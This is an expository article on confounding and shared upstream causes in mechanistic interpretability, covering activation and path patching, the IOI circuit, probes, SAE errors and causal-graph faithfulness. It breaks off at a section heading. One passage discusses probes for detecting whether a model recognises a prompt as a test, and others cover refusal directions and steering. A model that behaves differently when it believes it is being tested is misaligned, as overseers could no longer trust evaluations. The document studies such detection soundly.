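# Hidden confounders and shared upstream causes in causal claims about neural circuits

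## How researchers intervene on a network, and what confounding means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research in which researchers try to explain what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. Much of their evidence comes from interventions, in which they replace or remove an internal signal, record how the output changes, and infer what the part that carried the signal does. A component is any part of a network that researchers can intervene on in this way, such as an attention head or a single neuron. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour.

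Claims about circuits are causal claims, and the most familiar error in causal claims is confounding, where two things vary together because a third causes both. Statisticians and economists have worked out when data can rule this out. Neuroscientists met the problem in brains, where unrecorded cells can drive the recorded ones, long before anyone intervened on a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu, et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes recent calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. To meet that standard, a researcher has to know which causal quantity an experiment measured.

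### The network as a causal system

Most of these models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running sum that every component adds its output to and later components read from. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

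Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head forms a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every earlier position. The match determines how much of each position's value vector the head brings over. An earlier component can therefore influence a head through the query or the key, which affect which positions the head reads from, or through the value, which affects what it copies. The other main components are the MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the stream at one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every possible next token, and the logits determine the probabilities. GPT-2 small, the model used in much of the work below, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. By convention, "head 9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

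A forward pass, one run from prompt to logits, is a deterministic causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines such a model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Researchers don't have to guess a neural network's causal graph, because it is the computation graph itself (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*). The prompt is the exogenous variable, meaning that its value comes from outside the model, and the same prompt always produces the same activations.

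A researcher can record every activation in a neural network and set any of them to any value. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, called networks "completely closed and controlled systems" and concluded that the usual problems with unobserved variables do not arise. They are right that every activation can be observed, but the prompt affects all of them. Thousands of internal signals therefore vary together from one prompt to the next, and observing them all does not show what any one of them does.

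### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right continuation becomes "John". For each prompt, the researcher records the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Its exponential is the ratio of the two names' probabilities. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name for GPT-2 small. At that difference, the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

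Activation patching then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and note the logit difference.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, note the logit difference again, and save the activation of the component under study, for instance the output of head 9.9 at the last position.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, but overwrite that head's output with the saved one. Everything after the head recomputes from the altered stream.
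4. Compare the logit difference of this patched run with the other two.

If the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 1.4, the patch has moved the output by 2.1 out of a possible 7, or 30 per cent of the way from the clean value to the corrupted one.

The choice of prompts largely determines which components patching finds. Both prompts here are English sentences about a shop, and both call for a name. A component that responds only to these shared features has much the same activation in either run, so patching it changes almost nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a patch traces only the difference between two prompts. Patching with the pair above finds components that track which name is the indirect object and where it appears. If the corrupted prompt instead names three unrelated people, patching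 also finds components that respond to a name occurring twice.

The procedure just described is noising: the researcher puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and looks for damage. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and looks for recovery. Researchers usually read damage as a sign that the component is necessary and recovery as a sign that it is sufficient. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbot answers, builds that reading into its patching modes. But the two methods can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that depends on A and B. If C needs both, noising A alone breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, denoising A restores the behaviour, but noising A does no harm. So a component is "necessary" or "sufficient"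 only given the state of everything else in that run.

In denoising, restoring a single late component's clean activation can recover a behaviour even when many earlier components are essential to it, because that activation already reflects their clean outputs.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average or to its value on another input, much as a neuroscientist lesions a brain region and looks for a deficit. For each sentence template, Wang and colleagues used an average over sentences with three unrelated names. This average keeps what is constant, such as the fact that a head outputs a name, but removes what varies, such as which name it outputs. Setting components to zero gave them noisy results, and the choice of replacement value can change what an ablation appears to show. Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that an ablation tests whether a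 network uses a concept but doesn't show how the network uses it.

### Edge knockout

Patching a component changes what every later component receives from it, which is often too broad an intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast two arrangements that ordinary patching of components A and B cannot distinguish. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B also reads from A and boosts or dampens the result. An edge knockout can distinguish them because it cuts or replaces what one component sends to a single later component, leaving its other outputs unchanged.

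The usual method is path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced. To measure what a sender head passes to a receiver, they first run the original prompt and a new prompt and save all activations. They then rerun the original prompt with the sender set to its value from the new prompt and every other head frozen at its original value, and save the receiver's resulting input. Freezing the other heads blocks influence through them, but the MLPs recompute, so the measurement still includes influence through MLPs. Finally, they run the original prompt again, replace only the receiver's input with the saved one, let everything downstream compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

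Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the idea to any set of paths, and a two-layer network is enough to show how. If each layer adds its output to the stream, the output is

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x occurs four times, once for each path through the network. Give each occurrence its own label:

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

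Feeding another prompt to x₃ alone changes what the first layer sends to the second and leaves the first layer's direct contribution, f₀(x₁), untouched.

### Confounders, mediators and the do-operator

In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) describe their subject as the study of the consequences of interventions, and say it requires more assumptions than studying association. An example from *Introduction to statistical causal inference* shows why. People who eat more apples have less heart disease. Apples may protect the heart, or people who eat apples may have a better diet in general, which protects them. In the second case, diet is a confounder, a variable that causes both the supposed cause and the outcome.

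Suppose half of a population eats well, and in this half 80 per cent of people eat an apple a day and 10 per cent get heart disease. In the half that eats badly, 20 per cent eat an apple a day and 20 per cent get heart disease. Within each half, eating apples makes no difference to the risk. Yet across the whole population, 12 per cent of apple-eaters get heart disease, against 18 per cent of the others. The 12 per cent is P(disease | apple), the rate among people who happen to eat apples. Advice should depend instead on P(disease | do(apple)), the rate if everybody were made to eat an apple a day whatever their diet. The do-operator shows that a value is set rather than observed. This rate is 15 per cent, the same as if nobody ate apples.

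The causal quantity that a study sets out to measure is its estimand, which here is the difference between the two do-rates, or zero. Identification means showing that, under stated assumptions, the available data determine the estimand's value. They do if the survey recorded diet and diet is the only confounder. The illness rates among apple-eaters in each diet group, weighted by the size of the group, then give the do-rate for eating apples, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 per cent. Estimation means computing that figure from a finite sample. Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* covers identification before estimation. This order makes sense because, if diet were unrecorded, a survey of ten million people would measure the 12 and 18 per cent very precisely but still leave the effect of apples unknown.

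A randomised trial avoids this confounding by using a coin flip to assign who eats apples, so people's usual diet no longer affects who eats them. Overwriting an activation is similar because it replaces the value that earlier components would have produced with one from elsewhere.

Unlike a confounder, a mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin acts on the disease too. The drug has an indirect effect through aspirin and a direct effect by all other routes. Researchers adjust for a confounder to remove a distortion, but if they hold a mediator fixed, they remove part of the effect they are studying.

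### Where patching came from

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this method to gender bias in language models. The prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect of the change is the proportional increase in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

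To see how much of this passes through one neuron, write f(x, z) for the output when the prompt is x and the neuron has the value z, and let z(x) be the value that the neuron takes by itself on x. For a change of prompt from x to x′, and in plain differences:

- total effect: f(x′, z(x′)) − f(x, z(x))
- natural indirect effect: f(x, z(x′)) − f(x, z(x))
- natural direct effect: f(x′, z(x)) − f(x, z(x))

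To measure the indirect effect, researchers keep "nurse" in the prompt and give the neuron the value it would have had with "man". If x is the clean prompt, this is noising. The direct effect measures how much the input affects the output through every route that avoids the neuron, and measuring it requires the denoising run, f(x′, z(x)). Nobody can observe these effects in an individual patient, because the same person cannot both take the drug and not take it, but researchers can run the same sentence through a model under any number of interventions. Vig and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small and found that intervening on a chosen set of 10 of its 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them at once.

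A second line of work uses a stricter test, which predicts the exact output after an intervention. Geiger and colleagues (2021) start from a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. For example, a network that adds three numbers might first sum the first two and store the result at some location L. To test this, researchers can run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activation at L with the one from (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis holds, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Any other output counts against the hypothesis, even if it differs from the original output. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, and likewise for the location that stores the third number, the simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the algorithm's variables correspond to interventions on the network's parts.

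Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines it generally as an intervention in which every replaced variable takes a value that it has on some input. Each value is therefore natural by itself, but the combination of values may not be.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues used these tools for the most detailed circuit that anyone had described in a language model at the time, and researchers have tested new methods on it ever since. They built sentences from 15 templates. In 99.3 per cent of them GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject. (The choice of score matters: *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the same model and task, puts accuracy at 79.7 per cent on its own measure.) The proposed algorithm is simple: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice,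 and output the other. The circuit consists of 26 heads in seven groups. For the clean prompt above, the published account assigns them these roles:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
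| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal by another route, using the record that the previous-token heads left |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last position, pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S is the subject) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name to which they attend |
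| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until someone knocks out the name movers |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using path patching to find which heads affect the logits directly, then which heads affect the queries of the name movers, and so on towards the input. At each stage they added other kinds of evidence. This evidence is strong for the name movers, which put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. A calculation from their weights also shows that they copy a name from input to output more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, the researchers built sentences that scrambled either the identity of the repeated name or its position, and found that position mattered more. The evidence for the duplicate-token heads is weaker.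 It consists of path patching and attention patterns, and the researchers write that they left out further checks for lack of time.

When the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, it kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, a measure known as faithfulness. The circuit did less well when they searched for sets of its heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing the worst set produced a gap of 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56. The researchers also did not intervene on the MLPs in their main experiments, although ablating every MLP after the first layer destroys the behaviour.

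### From a change in the output to a claim about function

Patching measures how much the output changes on particular prompts, with a particular replacement and the rest of the network in a particular state. Estimating this effect poses little difficulty, because researchers can compute it exactly for any one pair of prompts and then average over enough pairs. It is harder to get from that effect to a claim such as "this head moves names". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues keep the two apart by defining localisation as finding which parts matter for a behaviour, whatever those parts compute. They also tested the textbook explanation of induction heads, in which each head needs only a few specific inputs. When they replaced every other input to the induction heads in a small two-layer transformer, the explanation accounted for only 28.2 per cent of what those heads contribute to predicting the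 next token. Allowing some extra paths raised the figure to 48.6 per cent.

Inferring a component's function from the effect of an intervention requires further assumptions, and four of these may fail. First, two components may vary together because an earlier one drives both, and the researcher may credit the wrong one. Second, a component's measured effect may depend on what the rest of the network is doing, so the same patch has a different effect in another setting. Third, a backup component may take over after an ablation, making an important component look dispensable. Fourth, the intervention may put the network into an off-distribution state, one that no natural input produces, where the output changes by a route that plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour.

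## Shared upstream causes and when an intervention removes them

Two components that read the same earlier signal will vary together even if neither affects the other. Suppose an early component produces a signal U, and two attention heads, A and B, both read it. B outputs U unchanged. A outputs U plus an unrelated quantity N. Only B affects the network's output, Y:

A = U + N,  B = U,  Y = B.

Let U and N be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. (A forward pass has no random noise, so N stands for some other property of the prompt that A responds to.)

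A researcher who records A and Y over many prompts and regresses Y on A gets a slope of Cov(A, Y)/Var(A) = 1/2. This slope is entirely due to confounding by U. Y depends only on B, so setting A directly doesn't change Y. For example, Y averages 1 over the prompts where A happens to equal 2, but it averages 0 if the researcher sets A to 2 on every prompt.

### Why setting a variable removes the confounding

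Setting A to a fixed value a replaces the equation A = U + N with A = a. U no longer affects A, so A's value carries no information about U. On a causal graph, confounding comes from a back-door path, a route between cause and outcome that starts with an arrow into the cause. Here the path is A ← U → B → Y, and the intervention deletes the arrow from U to A.

*CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical models that take both images and text, applies this argument to attention heads. An ambiguous image, for example, can make a head more active and also change the answer, so ranking heads by activity confuses correlation with influence. Fixing a head's output removes this confounding because neither the image nor any other shared cause can then change that output.

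In activation patching, the researcher chooses the inserted value rather than drawing it at random. This does not introduce confounding if the researcher compares the patched run with the ordinary run of the same prompt, because everything upstream of the patch is identical in both. A randomised trial balances such background factors only on average.

Classical confounding therefore does not bias the total effect of a clean intervention, meaning one that changes only the component. That effect may still depend on the state of other components, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies this dependence. *CRAFT* also attributes any change that remains after the intervention to one specific mechanism, the way the model settles conflicts between its inputs. Cutting the back-door path shows that the head's output matters, but it does not establish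 that mechanism. A shared cause can still mislead researchers about what the output represents and where the network computed it.

### Claims from correlations and probes

Shared causes can remain when nobody intervenes. This is usually the case in research on functional connectivity, which estimates links between neurons or brain regions from how their activity varies together. In *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, Mehler and Kording (2018) point out that a single unrecorded third neuron could produce any joint pattern of activity in two recorded ones. A recording might cover a few hundred neurons, each of which receives input from many unrecorded ones. Blocking all the back-door paths would often require recording millions of neurons.

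A shared cause can even reverse the sign of a correlation. In one of their examples, two brain states, such as two levels of attention, affect a pair of neurons in opposite ways. Suppose, for illustration, that neuron P averages 10 spikes and neuron Q averages 2 in one state, and these averages are swapped in the other. Within each state, P has a variance of 1 and every extra spike in P adds half a spike to Q. If a researcher pools equal amounts of data from both states without accounting for state, the regression slope of Q on P is −0.91, so P appears to suppress Q even though P excites Q.

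Mehler and Kording also blame terms such as "connectivity", "information flow" and "Granger causality", which suggest mechanisms although the underlying statistics are forms of correlation. Their examples include a 2008 paper that Kording co-wrote.

In a neural network, unlike in a brain, the researcher can record U and B as well as A. Adding B to the regression reduces A's slope to zero. But the researcher has to know which of many thousands of signals to add, and statistical methods for handling unrecorded common causes require their own assumptions.

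A probe is a classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech, and that later layers may never use what the probe reads. A probe on head A would recover U fairly well, even though A has no effect on the output. This is why *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) treats patching as a do-operation but probing as a measure of correlation.

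*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests the difference on a model that labels statements true or false. The experiment uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, each a fixed direction with a strength. Some features aligned with a truth probe, but their gradients showed that small changes in them would barely affect the answer. Ablating these features shifted the probe's reading by a relative 0.24, compared with 0.05 for features that ranked high on both probe alignment and gradient. Ablating the second group flipped far more answers, which is partly expected because its features were selected for gradients that predicted an effect on the answer. The first group is more informative, because ablating it shifted the probe's reading so much with so little effect on the model's answers.

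Researchers often seek causal evidence by ablating the direction a probe found. If the model's accuracy hardly drops, they conclude that the model doesn't need the information. This conclusion would be wrong in the two-head example, where a probe finds U in A and ablating A changes nothing, but the output depends entirely on U through B. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports this pattern in real models. After each ablation, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations, and it regained the original probe's accuracy in every case because the layer held the same quantity in other directions. Jiang then removed these directions one by one until no linear probe could recover the quantity, and compared the damage to performance with that from removing the same number of random directions. Most of the model's task performance depended on representations that had looked irrelevant.

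### Patches, prompts and directions that change too much

An intervention separates head A from head B only if it changes one without the other. Both heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so patching the whole stream after them replaces both outputs. The model's output then changes by the full amount, and a researcher studying A may credit A with the effect.

The same mistake can be hard to see in code. A standard transformer layer joins its heads' outputs end to end in one long vector, then multiplies that vector by an output matrix. Each head has its own block of numbers until this projection, which mixes contributions from all the heads into every number. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses a copying task to compare a naive head ablation with one done before the projection. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057 across heads, and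 the five heads with the largest effects under each method did not overlap.

Clean and corrupted prompts can also differ in several ways at once, and a patch transmits every difference. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports a similar problem in probes meant to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test. Test prompts, unlike ordinary requests, tend to come in benchmark formats such as multiple choice. When the researchers rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark formats, a standard probe classified 94.5 per cent of them as tests. Training a probe on prompts in which format and purpose varied independently reduced this error to 7.2 per cent. The second probe also recognised every test rewritten in a casual style.

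Patching between the original two kinds of prompt would have the same flaw. The patch would causally affect the output, but the researcher couldn't tell whether format or purpose was responsible. Separating them would require rewriting the prompts so that only one property differs, since more prompts of the same two kinds would still differ in both.

A direction in activation space can also be confounded. Researchers often find a direction for a concept by subtracting the average activation on prompts without the concept from the average on prompts with it. If honest answers in their data are also more formal than dishonest ones, the result could equally be a direction for formality. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this example to argue that a label such as "honesty" applies to the combination of a direction and the examples used to find it.

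Research on refusal provides real cases. Harmful requests and refusals usually occur together, but *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that they correspond to different directions in the open-weight model GPT-OSS. The direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests is nearly perpendicular to the one that refusal depends on (their cosine is 0.16, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding various refusal directions to a model's activations at increasing strength raises refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. This trade-off appears at every strength, although some directions are more selective than others at moderate strength. A researcher who tested only harmful prompts could mistake a general tendency to refuse for a response to harm.

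### Relays

In the two-head example, patching B changes the output as much as patching U does. The patch correctly measures B's total effect, but B is only a relay, a component that passes on a result computed elsewhere.

An interchange intervention can't rule out a relay either. Suppose the network that adds three numbers copies its stored sum of the first two from location L to a later location M. Swapping in the value from another input at either location then produces the predicted total, so both pass the test, even though the addition happened before the sum reached M. To find where the network computes the sum, the researcher has to work backwards to the earliest location where a single patch changes the sum as a whole, and check that its inputs still hold the two numbers separately.

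Factual recall in language models has this structure. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports, based on patching experiments, that when a model completes a sentence about a named subject, early MLP layers process the relevant fact at the subject's position and attention later moves it to the last token. Restoring an attention head's clean output at the last token can therefore restore the right answer even though the head only moved the fact.

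Edges raise the same difficulty. In the example, cutting the edge from U to B has the same effect as cutting the edge from B to the output. Each knockout shows that the information travels along the edge, but not at which end it originated. The problem is worse if researchers draw an edge whenever ablating one component changes another many layers later, because such an edge may stand for a chain of relays, including components that nobody measured.

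Researchers also can't assume that the first component in a chain of two edges influences the last. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) observes that counterfactual dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. Suppose that ablating component P lowers component Q from 2 to 1, and that component R is active whenever Q is above zero. Ablating Q lowers it to zero and switches R off. So P affects Q and Q affects R, but ablating P leaves R unchanged.

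### Variables missing from the description

Many circuit descriptions use SAE features instead of raw activations, and an SAE's reconstruction is never perfect. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) write an activation as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x),

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength, b is a constant and ε(x) is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The error depends on the same activation as the features do, so it has the same upstream causes. If the signal from head B ended up in the error term, a graph made only of features could show A tracking the output and nothing to explain why.

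Marks and colleagues deal with this by making the errors nodes in the graph, so that researchers can measure and ablate them like features. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the errors accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in activations. Removing the residual stream errors still disrupted the model severely, while removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage. The share of variance that an SAE fails to explain is therefore a poor guide to how much the model relies on what the SAE misses.

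An error node shows how much influence the features don't account for and where it enters, but not what that influence represents, because the node is a whole vector with no interpretation. In the circuits that Marks and colleagues found with better SAEs, error nodes generally accounted for less of the total effect.

### When one component copies another exactly

If we remove N from the example, then A = U and B = U, so the two heads have identical values on every prompt. A regression of the output on both heads can determine only that their coefficients add up to 1, no matter how many natural prompts it uses. It fits equally well with coefficients of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 each. Setting A and then B to new values shows that only B affects the output.

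Exact copying also breaks the usual correspondence between a causal graph and the independences in the data. D-separation is a rule for reading independence off the graph. Two variables are d-separated given a set of other variables if that set blocks every path between them. For instance, knowing U blocks the path A ← U → B. The Markov condition requires d-separated variables to be independent in the data given the same variables. Statisticians call the converse condition faithfulness. It requires every independence in the data to correspond to a d-separation in the graph, and is unrelated to the faithfulness of a circuit.

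When A copies U, the converse fails. Once A is known, B adds no information about Y, so B and Y are independent given A. But the graph has an arrow from B to Y, and no set of variables can d-separate two variables joined by an arrow. Jorgensen gives the same case in a forum comment, where two variables both equal a third, so knowing one of them makes the other two independent despite the arrow between them. By a well-known theorem, such failures have probability zero in linear models with randomly drawn coefficients. Jorgensen objects that this gives no reassurance about variables that somebody constructed for a purpose, and the same applies to a network's weights, which training selects.

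Like copying, cancellation can violate the condition. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a cause that acts along two paths whose effects cancel exactly, so that cause and outcome look unrelated.

Algorithms that infer graphs from data can make serious errors as a result. The PC algorithm, a standard method, starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge whenever it finds the pair independent given some other variables. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) works through a chain like U → B → Y in which B is an exact function of U. B and Y are independent given U, so the algorithm deletes the edge between them. It also deletes the edge between U and Y, which are independent given B, and this leaves Y with no causes. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity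 Constraints* (2021) concludes that only interventions can identify a variable that its parents fully determine.

Drawing a better graph doesn't help, because d-separation can't represent the independences among some variables. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a list of numbers X, its mean M, and a variable Z that equals M plus noise. Z is independent of X given M, and also independent of M given X. In any graph where d-separation reproduced both facts, Z would also have to be independent of X and M taken together, but Z depends on M.

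Their alternative treats every variable as a function of a set of independent background factors. A variable's history is roughly the smallest set of factors needed to compute it. In the original two-head example, A's history is {U, N} and B's is {U}. The histories overlap, so A and B may be dependent. This definition works equally well for exact functions. Garrabrant and colleagues express interest in applying it to neural networks but don't do so.

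*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post on circuit evaluation, concludes that no faithful graph over a network's activations exists, because every neuron is an exact function of the layer below. This is a valid objection to inferring a graph from recorded activations, but the network's computation graph still correctly predicts what happens when someone sets an activation, because that prediction doesn't depend on faithfulness.

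Marks and colleagues show how an intervention can separate signals that coincide perfectly in the training data. They trained a classifier to predict profession on data in which gender predicted profession exactly. On balanced data, it got the profession right 61.9 per cent of the time, while its output matched gender 87.4 per cent of the time. They then ablated the SAE features that a human judged irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 per cent, and the match with gender fell to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. This required human judgement about the features because the training labels could not be used to distinguish profession from gender.

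### A puzzle about two inputs that are always equal

A puzzle from an online forum presents an objection to causal abstraction based on exact copying. A small model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. X₁ determines a middle variable, which determines the output, and X₂ has no effect on the output. The only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X₁ and X₂ are always equal. Someone proposes a simpler model, a chain from one input through a middle variable to the output, and wrongly matches the chain's input to X₂.

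The proposed chain passes the test. X₂ equals X₁ on both inputs, so the chain predicts the middle variable and the output correctly. If the researcher sets the middle variable to 1 on the input (0, 0), both models output 1. They agree under every other intervention on the middle variable too, so the chain counts as a valid abstraction even though it has an irrelevant input as the cause. It fails only on inputs where X₁ and X₂ differ. On (1, 0), for example, the chain predicts 0 and the real model outputs 1.

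One reply was that this is unsurprising, because for any abstraction that is valid on a limited set of inputs, one can construct an underlying model that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on a new one. Causal models, on this view, always need assumptions about their inputs. The puzzle's author agreed but said the complaint was that the abstraction gets the mechanism wrong even on the two original inputs. Another reply was that explanations for a narrow range of inputs are useful if they include their conditions, here "X₁ = X₂". The author answered that adding the condition would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good one.

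The account of the mechanism is correct, but the puzzle arises only because the test never sets the inputs separately. In a real network, a researcher can expose the error by changing the activation that carries X₁ without changing the one that carries X₂. However, this puts the network in a state that no permitted input produces, so its behaviour there may not reflect how it normally works.

### How far claims go beyond the evidence

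Joshi and colleagues put these problems in terms of Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung is association, such as a probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations. The second is intervention, such as a patch that changes how often the model refuses. The third is the counterfactual, such as whether a different activation would have led to a refusal on one particular prompt. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. For example, a layer's activations may predict refusal without causing it, because an earlier layer represents another concept that affects both.

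Three case studies illustrate the gap:

- **Patching.** Changing a set of components changes a behaviour, and the researchers call the set "the mechanism". Other components might have done the same, so the evidence supports only "a set that can change the behaviour".
- **Sparse autoencoders.** An SAE reconstructs activations accurately from a few features, and the researchers say that it has found the model's concepts. Many different sets of features can reconstruct the activations about equally well.
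- **Steering.** Adding a direction reliably makes a model refuse more or sound more polite, and the researchers say that the model represents refusal or politeness there. The direction may combine several concepts or work by a shortcut that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

Joshi and colleagues class most patching evidence as interventional and consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable. This is too strict for claims about raw activations. A forward pass is deterministic, so rerunning the prompt with one activation changed gives the exact counterfactual output. Their caution does apply to claims about a concept such as honesty, because rerunning the prompt can't show that the changed activation represented only honesty.

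Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of wording in 50 interpretability papers. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated 185 claims, and 53.5 per cent used language from a higher rung of the causal ladder than their evidence. Leaving out cases that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowered the figure to 47 per cent. Seven language models repeated the ratings and agreed only moderately. The study measures how readers might interpret a sentence, and Joshi and colleagues say that nobody should cite it as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable.

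### Agreement as validation in a single-cell model

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied two transformers trained on gene activity in individual cells. For one of them, Geneformer, Kendiukhov ablated each of 120 SAE features in turn on 200 cells and recorded how features in later layers changed. Each large and consistent change was counted as an edge, giving 52,116 edges. Each ablation subtracted only the chosen feature's contribution and left the SAE's error in place, so it did not also remove variables the SAE had failed to capture.

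Kendiukhov then compared these edges with an earlier co-activation graph, which linked features that are active together more often than expected by chance. Between 91 and 95 per cent of the target features of traced edges were also targets of co-activation links. He concludes that the agreement validates both methods.

The comparison can't support this, because nearly every feature was a co-activation target to begin with. Each layer has 4,608 features:

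| Layers | Share of all features that are co-activation targets | Share of traced targets that are co-activation targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

Choosing the traced targets at random would have produced almost the same agreement. The largest excess over chance, between layers 0 and 5, is about 18 features out of 1,113. The two graphs had no source features in common, so no edge could appear in both. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, use the term "validation metric substitution" for the general habit of reporting a good score in place of the assumptions that would justify a causal claim. A real test would compute co-activation for the same 120 source features and compare the graphs edge by edge. Pairs like A and B, which are active together but don't respond to each other's ablation, would reveal shared causes.

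An edge between two features can include effects relayed through a third. Kendiukhov reports that a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 affects another in layer 5, which affects a cell-division feature in layer 17. He also reports an edge from the layer 0 feature to the layer 17 feature and reads it as a connection that skips layer 5. But his method recomputes every layer after the ablated one, so the effect on layer 17 includes whatever passes through layer 5. Showing a separate route would require holding the layer 5 feature fixed. He also reports that a DNA-metabolism feature in layer 5 affects features with the same label in layers 6 and 10. He describes this as the feature reinforcing itself, but the residual stream may simply be carrying the same signal forward.

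Kendiukhov's last test used experiments in which biologists had suppressed individual genes in living cells. The edges correctly predicted the direction of change in another gene's activity in 56.4 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent by chance, and they predicted almost nothing about the size of the change. He concludes that the models learned which genes are active together rather than which genes control which. Two genes controlled by the same regulator are correlated in the training data, and a model can build that correlation into its own computation. Ablating a feature then reveals a cause inside the model but not the shared cause in the cell.

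## Interaction between a component and the rest of the network

Overwriting a component's activation removes confounding by its upstream causes, but the size of the effect can still depend on what the rest of the network is doing. Corrupting a head in the clean run may do almost no harm, even though restoring the same head in the corrupted run repairs most of the damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the difference between these two results is an interaction effect, and that the usual patching experiment includes it in the component's own contribution.

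### Three effects from four runs

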